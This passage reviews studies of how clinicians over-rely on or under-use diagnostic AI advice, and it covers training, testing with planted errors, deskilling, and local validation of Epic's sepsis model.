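When no alert appears, the odds of sepsis are 5 to 855, and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability only to about 3%. Reaching 10% would require a ratio of 19. A doctor can be right to treat a patient the system has not flagged, but she needs stronger evidence than she would for a flagged patient.

In practice, doctors need a rough sense of how strong a finding is and whether it is new. They do not multiply odds at the bedside, and they will rarely find a published likelihood ratio for patients who already have an alert.

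### Following wrong advice

Doctors often fail at the fourth step by giving the output too much weight. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating on the standard BI-RADS scale that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Neither figure measures how well they rate mammograms without advice, so the gap includes any help from the correct suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones.

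Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did measure what experts could do alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with the AI (7%), an expert who had been correct unaided was wrong along with the AI. In 29, correct advice from the AI fixed an expert's error. The experts' changes of side were therefore harmful more often than helpful, even though their estimates moved closer to the truth on average.

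The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk that an expert follows a wrong suggestion must be higher. On the other hand, visual estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and some experts might have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any AI. Rosbach and colleagues also imposed a ten-second countdown for half of the images. It did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it did make them worse, with estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

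Doctors and software can also make the same mistake independently, so a doctor who makes the same error as an AI was not necessarily misled by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, controlled for this by also running their AI in the background of consultations where the doctor could not see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. The difference could be due to chance.

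There is some evidence that the label "AI" itself affects how people judge a recommendation. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos report that Greek teachers corrected a mark that was too harsh less fully when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague, but that the label made no difference for lenient marks.

Experiments like these include a lot of wrong advice so that its effects can be measured. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. With a good system in routine use, the benefit of correct advice can easily outweigh the harm from wrong advice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two readers. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

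### When the system withholds its answer

Software could limit any harm from wrong advice by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 259 clinicians. The cases were patients in acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI predicted each condition separately. Because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, they could withhold all the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones. In place of each withheld prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

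The table gives the results for the predictions chosen for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without AI. They apparently took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed predictions may have come to mind more easily.

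Users therefore need to know what it means when their system gives no alert. In the invented hospital, the absence of an alert lowers the probability of sepsis from 5% to 0.6%. But when software gives no answer because it is uncertain, the doctor should judge the condition as she would without the software.

### Explanations and citations

Another proposed remedy is to show users the basis for a prediction, so that they can reject it if the basis is poor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with an earlier set of clinicians who also judged patients with respiratory failure. Half of the 457 clinicians saw explanations (OR Manager, *Study*, 2023). Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and these made clinicians less accurate. The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features,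 such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians regain accuracy (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

Hospital physicians know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely reason for the failure. Clinicians may not have known how to read the explanations, or may not have treated them as a reason to doubt the prediction.

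Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

Language models can explain their advice in words, and the results for these explanations look better at first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible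 diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors detect errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when it came with almost no reasoning. They went wrong much more often when given a list of five diagnoses, adopting a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%). The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant effect in the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong.

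Citations can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

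The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. The published figures imply that at least one source supported about 85% of the AI's correct answers and 46% of its wrong ones, as judged by a majority vote of three physicians. A supporting source therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 65%. The lack of any supporting source has a ratio of about 0.27, which lowers that probability from 50% to about 22%. Finding no supporting source is thus stronger evidence about an answer than finding one.

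### How far experience protects

Two radiology experiments, the mammography study and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readers at three levels of experience. In the second, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. The lower two rows of the table cover scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

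| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |

The false aneurysms did not sway very experienced readers, but this finding rests on only 30 readings per group. In the larger mammography study, experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, but still far less accurate than when it was right. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced experts moved less toward the AI's estimate, but the harmful changes occurred even though most participants had over 15 years of experience.

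Length of training seems to matter as well. In the study of withheld predictions, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before also did better when the AI withheld a prediction. The share of needed treatments they missed was 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the other clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the clinicians who had used such software were also older and more likely to be physicians.

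Resisting advice is useful only if the advice is wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors of ear medicine accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases and residents in 82%. But when the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all clinicians, the final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's recommendation and 32% of those where they rejected it.

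### Rejecting correct advice

Concern about automation bias can lead people to overlook the opposite mistake, which is relying too little on good advice. That mistake drew wide attention with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which fifty American physicians worked on up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

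Physicians in the trial had to think of their own questions for the chatbot, whereas the researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a carefully refined prompt. Some physicians may never have received the answers that earned GPT-4 its score of 92%, so the trial does not show that physicians rejected good advice. The estimate of GPT-4's advantage over physicians with conventional resources was also imprecise, at anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

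Everett and colleagues used the same type of cases but removed much of this difficulty by having physicians paste in the whole case. Physicians now did clearly better with the AI (82% to 85%) than without it (75%). Their scores with the AI were not significantly below that of the AI alone, which was 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

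The clearest evidence of rejected advice comes from a trial with a later model, GPT-5. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, who could name up to three diagnoses per case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis in 37% of cases without AI and 58% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77%. Everyone in the AI group saw the same fixed suggestions, so poor prompting cannot explain why they did worse than GPT-5 alone. In 178 cases the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and the participant's final answer was still wrong in 93 of them.

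Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but this figure probably overstates the group's resistance to bad advice. About a quarter of the group's first answers were correct, so the 69 seem to be nearly all of its correct first answers, including many cases where GPT-5 was probably right too.

The problem extends beyond language models. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI ranked patients by risk better than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its results did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

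### When an override improves the decision

Whether overrides help depends on how well a doctor chooses them. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and the AI is right in 180 of those and the doctor in 80. She makes 900 correct decisions if she always follows the AI, but only 800 if she overrides it at every disagreement.

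She does better than the AI only if her overrides in the 80 cases outnumber those in the 180. For example, 60 good overrides and 30 bad ones would bring the total to 930. To break even, she has to be 2.25 times (180/80) as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. The more accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, the higher this ratio has to be.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right and the dermatologist's first answer wrong 171 times, and the reverse was true 48 times. To do as well as they would have by accepting every AI answer, the dermatologists had to reject wrong advice at about 3.6 times the rate at which they rejected right advice. They kept their correct answer in 65% of the 48 cases and failed to adopt the AI's correct answer in 36% of the 171, a ratio of only 1.8. The published counts imply that accepting every answer would have made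 87.5% of decisions correct. The dermatologists reached 82.6% with the AI's help, well above the 70.8% they reached alone.

Most of these trials put overrides at a disadvantage because they give the doctor and the AI the same written case or image. The doctor has no patient to examine or relative to question, so she cannot add the kind of new finding that lowered the probability of sepsis from 32% to 9%. Overrides may therefore be better at the bedside than in these trials. But the emergency physicians who treated bleeding patients had such information and were still less accurate overall than a simple score.

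When a doctor disagrees with the software, it matters whether she has information that the software lacks. If she does, and that information is strong enough, she has good grounds to override even a very accurate system. If she has only interpreted the same data differently, it is usually better to follow whichever of the two has been more accurate in similar cases. She can seldom work that out from her own patients, so she needs accuracy figures drawn from many more cases.

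## What training changes in users

A course can tell users how accurate their system is, which data it reads and where it tends to fail. It is harder to establish whether they then make better decisions. Surveys provide limited evidence of this because people who take courses may already be more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, Romanian nurses who had taken governance training were more likely to use an early-warning system as their hospital's procedure required, but the link was not significant after statistical weighting.

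A convincing trial would train some users and not others, then compare how both groups handle correct and wrong AI advice. Three trials from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan come close, but every doctor in them had already taken a training course.

### Trained doctors with and without a language model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 licensed physicians, run from December 2024 to May 2025. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS. All the physicians took 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognize wrong answers. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o, in addition to their usual resources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases.

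The 58 physicians who finished scored 71.4% on average with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. They took about ten minutes per case either way. In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who had not taken a course like the one in Lahore gained only two points from GPT-4. This comparison alone does not show that the Lahore course caused the larger gain.

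| | American physicians, no course (medians) | Lahore physicians, 20-hour course (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 74% | 43% |
| With AI | 76% | 71% |
| AI alone | 92% | about 83% |

The table suggests another explanation. The Lahore physicians had much more room to improve, because they scored only 43% without AI. With it, they still scored 11.5 points below the AI working alone, compared with 16 points for the Americans. This gap was only slightly smaller after a course, and the difference could come from the newer model, the cases or the physicians. To measure what the course contributed, the trial would have needed a group of untrained Lahore physicians with access to GPT-4o.

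The physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Physicians taught simply to accept the AI's answer would have done worse in some of these cases.

### Trained doctors who receive wrong advice

The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in the summer of 2025 and appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. Its 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

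About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with advice that contained errors.

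The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If scores on the other three did not change, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. If the errors did not affect physicians who never consulted the AI, scores fell by about 40 points among those who did.

The comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. It therefore does not show that the physicians would have scored 14 points higher without AI. Separating the two effects would require a group that received no advice.

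The trial had no untrained group either. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. As Sánchez points out, the trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but it does not measure the effect of training or show that training is useless.

Adding 44 untrained physicians would have revealed the effect of training only if that effect is large. At the precision the trial reported, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points between the two groups' losses, for example 26 points without training and 14 with it. Researchers would need about 240 physicians to find out whether a course halves the loss from 14 points to 7.

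In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect resembles that of any wrong information. An earlier experiment that Sánchez reviews supports them, since the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The Greek teachers are evidence against this view, because they corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed an AI had given them, though they were not judging patients.

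If Zwaan and her co-authors are right, a course about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem, because doctors also have to evaluate advice from colleagues and textbooks. The researchers also look for an alternative to uniform skepticism, which can make doctors less accurate. In the earlier Lahore trial, the AI alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, so more suspicion of every answer could easily have lowered their scores. Doctors would do better to scrutinize only the advice that is likely to be wrong, but they need some way to recognize it.

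### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports a trial that gave physicians such a signal. Seventy-two physicians worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included to give physicians a realistic expectation. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the current case, shown as a number and a red, yellow or green signal based on the average judgment of three other language models.

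Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be slight or about as large as the loss in the previous trial. Because the group received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

This trial also didn't test the effect of training, since participants in both groups had taken at least ten hours of it, according to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz. The traffic light gave physicians new information, so they could score higher without getting better at judging advice. Some may have transferred their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light.

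That can still be worthwhile if the other models detect ChatGPT's errors. The trial may have made this easier than usual, because the researchers planted the errors and three independent models were unlikely to make the same ones. In practice, several models may fail on the same difficult case, and the physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that buys such a tool would have to measure how often this happens.

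### Warnings about errors

Warnings are much easier to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants imagined that they were clinicians and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The correct answer depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells. Participants classified the first 60 samples with help from an AI that systematically made one type of error, then classified another 25 alone.

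Before the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some learned that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest received no figure. Emphasizing the errors made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced this carry-over. But in the third, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI.

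The task favored skeptics because participants could see for themselves which color predominated and could do well without the AI. But the kidney specialists did much better with GPT-5 than without it, so a warning that led them to ignore it would have made them do worse.

The result on wording is still useful for course writers. A course could tell users of the invented sepsis alert that one alert in three is correct or that two in three are false. The second wording seems more likely to make them check. The course should also tell them that only 0.6% of patients without an alert have sepsis.

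### Drills and feedback

Users can also practice on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause to reconsider the diagnosis whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. These proposals are sensible, but they do not come from a trial. However, Vicente and Matute note that in some studies people who see an AI fail at the start follow it less, and that they may become too reluctant to use it. A drill with only wrong advice would teach users to reject everything the AI recommends.

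In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better, a problem that practice might correct.

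All the students heard the lecture, so the exercise measured the effect of the chatbot, not the teaching. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such exercises with a faculty-led discussion. A teacher could then show each student which changes had helped, which the students seem unable to judge themselves.

Practicing doctors might benefit from similar feedback on their own overrides, but there is little direct evidence. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one of them, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at assessing their own performance but left their results on the difficult cases about the same. Liu also cites an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which feedback meant to calibrate users' trust added little accuracy, while making the automation more transparent did help.

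Feedback on overrides is also limited by how few alerts each clinician sees. If the invented hospital's 140 weekly alerts are spread evenly over 50 clinicians, each gets about three a week, of which about one is correct. In six months, a clinician sees about 23 correct alerts. If she tends to override one correct alert in five, she would make between four and five of these mistakes on average, but could easily make two or eight by chance. Her record would therefore be weak evidence of whether she had improved since the previous six months.

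The share of alerts she overrides is easier to count but hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean that users accept alerts uncritically or that the system is accurate, and that a high rate may be a sign of alert fatigue. Useful feedback therefore has to include what happened to the patients. Even a few cases with known outcomes could be worth discussing with her, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of her skill.

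### Loss of skill through reliance on AI

Clinical skill probably protects users against wrong advice, as the comparisons of experienced and inexperienced readers suggest. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports the same pattern in written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the more advanced doctors, although only 20 residents took part. If regular use of AI weakens clinical skill, it may also make users less able to notice the AI's errors.

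The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centers had introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

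The study was not a randomized trial, and Sánchez lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations. Three months of data also cannot show whether a loss of skill would last.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

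| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced group performed significantly differently from how they had before using it. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged. But the data for the experienced group are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

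The two studies can also both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance when the software was on, which could explain how a habit of searching less develops. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI for most patients and expects staff to manage without it during an outage.

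In another study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years after the software arrived, and that it improved among endoscopists who already found many adenomas. Endoscopists may have gained skill through experience in that time, which could hide some loss from relying on AI.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, calls for professionals who use AI to have structured practice without it, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In medicine, such practice could mean worse care for some patients. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists were less likely to find a polyp in a patient when they worked without AI. Practicing on recorded cases avoids this problem. For X-rays or mammograms, the doctor could also read the image alone before the AI checks it.

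Sánchez proposes that departments also measure unassisted performance at regular intervals. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 330 unassisted colonoscopies, by the formula used earlier for the sepsis alert. The average endoscopist in the Polish study performed 34 in three months and would need almost two and a half years to reach 330, while all 19 together would need about seven weeks. A department can find out fairly soon whether its staff as a whole are losing skill, but it would take much longer to identify which endoscopists are.

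### What to teach users

A course on the hypothetical sepsis alert should start with the hospital's own figures. Users need to know how many alerts are false, how many sepsis cases the system misses, and which patients it has not been tested on. They also need to practice telling the absence of an alert from a message that the system could not give an answer, because the experiment with withheld predictions suggests that an explanation alone is not enough.

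The course should also cover which data the system already uses, such as the pulse in the sepsis alert. Chatbot users should check the facts they enter. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who planted one false detail in each of 300 written cases. Six language models accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average. Better prompts reduced this to 44%, so teaching people to write prompts can help, but they still need to check the facts they enter.

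Users should spend most of their practice on cases where they decide whether to accept advice, with an explanation afterward. Some of the advice should be correct but surprising, because users who practice only on errors never learn the consequences of rejecting good advice. They should also practice recording why they overrode advice and reporting suspected faults, since both are part of the task.

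### Testing users with planted errors

The Lahore physicians had completed a course on AI and still followed wrong recommendations, so a written exam about AI cannot show whether users judge its advice well. A better test gives users new cases, some with correct advice and some with planted errors, and reports the two results separately. Suppose three doctors, who would each get 80% of the cases right without AI advice, take a test with 40 correct and 20 wrong recommendations.

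| | Right answers after correct advice | Right answers after wrong advice | Test total | Expected accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 67% | 90% |
| Ignores the AI | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts selectively | 38 of 40 | 14 of 20 | 87% | 92.5% |

The doctor who ignores the AI gets a higher total score on the test than the one who accepts all its advice. In practice, the doctor who accepts everything would do better, because a much larger share of the advice is wrong in the test than in actual use. A hospital should weight the scores on correct and incorrect advice by how often its own system is right.

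In an experiment on judging art that Liu reanalyzed, participants who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people erred more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A test that includes only planted errors would reward users who reject good advice.

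Liu also recommends comparing each person's answers before and after they see the advice. A doctor who answers 10 of the 20 wrong-advice cases correctly may have been misled in several of the others, or may have known only 10 of the answers to begin with. A doctor who was misled needs practice in judging advice, while one who didn't know the answers needs more medical training. A hospital can tell which is needed only if doctors answer once before seeing the advice.

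The planted errors should include findings that the AI misses. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British radiology readers looked at 60 breast examinations with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers who had practiced only on false alarms would be unprepared for this kind of error.

A test of whether users rely on an AI appropriately also needs a correct answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with an AI, and researchers later corrected the key with the help of independent radiologists. Corrections to five of the 27 images changed 101 judgments from over-reliance to appropriate reliance and 51 the opposite way, about 11% of all judgments in total. In those 101 cases, participants had agreed with an AI that was right,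 but the original key would have counted this as a mistake.

Even a good test is too imprecise to certify individuals unless it is long. Suppose a doctor must resist the wrong advice in at least 14 of the 20 cases that contain it to pass. A doctor who resists 70% of wrong advice in the long run would fail 39% of the time, while one who resists only half would pass 6% of the time. Failing is a reason for more practice and a second test, but hardly for barring someone from using the system.

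The same test is more reliable for judging a course, because it combines the results of many users. A hospital could randomly assign staff to take the course in spring or autumn, then test everyone in summer on cases not used in the course. The autumn group would be the untrained comparison that the Lahore trials lacked, and everyone would still get the training. If the spring group rejected more wrong advice than the autumn group and accepted as much correct advice, the hospital would have good evidence that the course works. Testing the spring group again a year later would show whether the benefit lasts.

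## The auditor's task of testing a system before use

Well-trained users cannot make up for a system that performs badly on their hospital's patients. An auditor can check the system's performance before staff start using it through local validation, which means testing it on the hospital's own patients and data. The safest way is to run the system silently, so that it scores every patient but nobody on the wards sees the scores and they cannot affect treatment. The auditor then compares the scores with what happened to the patients.

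Each step of a local validation takes its own statistical skill.

| Step | Statistical skill | Mistake made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended use | Turning a clinical purpose into a measurable question | Testing whether an alert ever fires, when doctors need it before they suspect sepsis themselves |
| Draw the sample | Calculating sample size; recognizing selection | Collecting thousands of patients but too few with the condition |
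| Obtain the reference standard | Estimating the effect of wrong or missing diagnoses | Blaming the system for an error in the records |
| Choose measures and thresholds in advance | Knowing what each measure depends on | Reporting whichever threshold happened to look best |
| Compute intervals | Handling small numbers and repeated observations | Treating 9 out of 10 as proof of 90% |
| Compare subgroups | Correcting for many comparisons; allowing for base rates | Taking a chance difference for a real one, or the reverse |
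| Recommend use, restricted use or rejection | Weighing benefit against harm under uncertainty | Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" |

### Epic's sepsis model in outside tests

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported ranking scores between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance, and QRISK2 scored 0.771. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. They found a ranking score of 0.63, along with the 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value mentioned earlier.

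Later studies of the first version found similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites, including Michigan, and found a ranking score of 0.65. Scores at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the sites belonged to a single network and covered that whole range, so even a test at another hospital in the same network may be a poor guide to local performance.

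Only some of Epic's figures were too high. Its deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, scored 0.80 in Epic's own tests and 0.79 in outside tests. Its end-of-life index scored much lower in outside tests (0.76) than in Epic's own (0.89). Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, in which case even the outside figures are too high.

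Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own data. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the old one had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%, roughly half that of the new one. The old version's ranking scores were 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's were 0.82 to 0.92. The old version may have done worse because it used antibiotics as an input, so its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. All four health systems had retrained the new version, so the comparison cannot show how it performs before retraining.

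### Deciding what counts as success

The same software can look better or worse depending on how the auditor defines the outcome. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group based in Boston. The researchers retrained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, used it to score 198,494 later ones, and judged the scores against three established definitions of sepsis.

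| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Ranking score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used mainly in research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Used for hospital quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The third definition, which public health agencies use for surveillance, produced a ranking score of 0.85. An auditor who picked a definition after seeing the results could therefore report a score as low as 0.85 or as high as 0.94. The predictive values in the table come from thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity. The definition with the better ranking score had the lower predictive value, partly because fewer patients met it.

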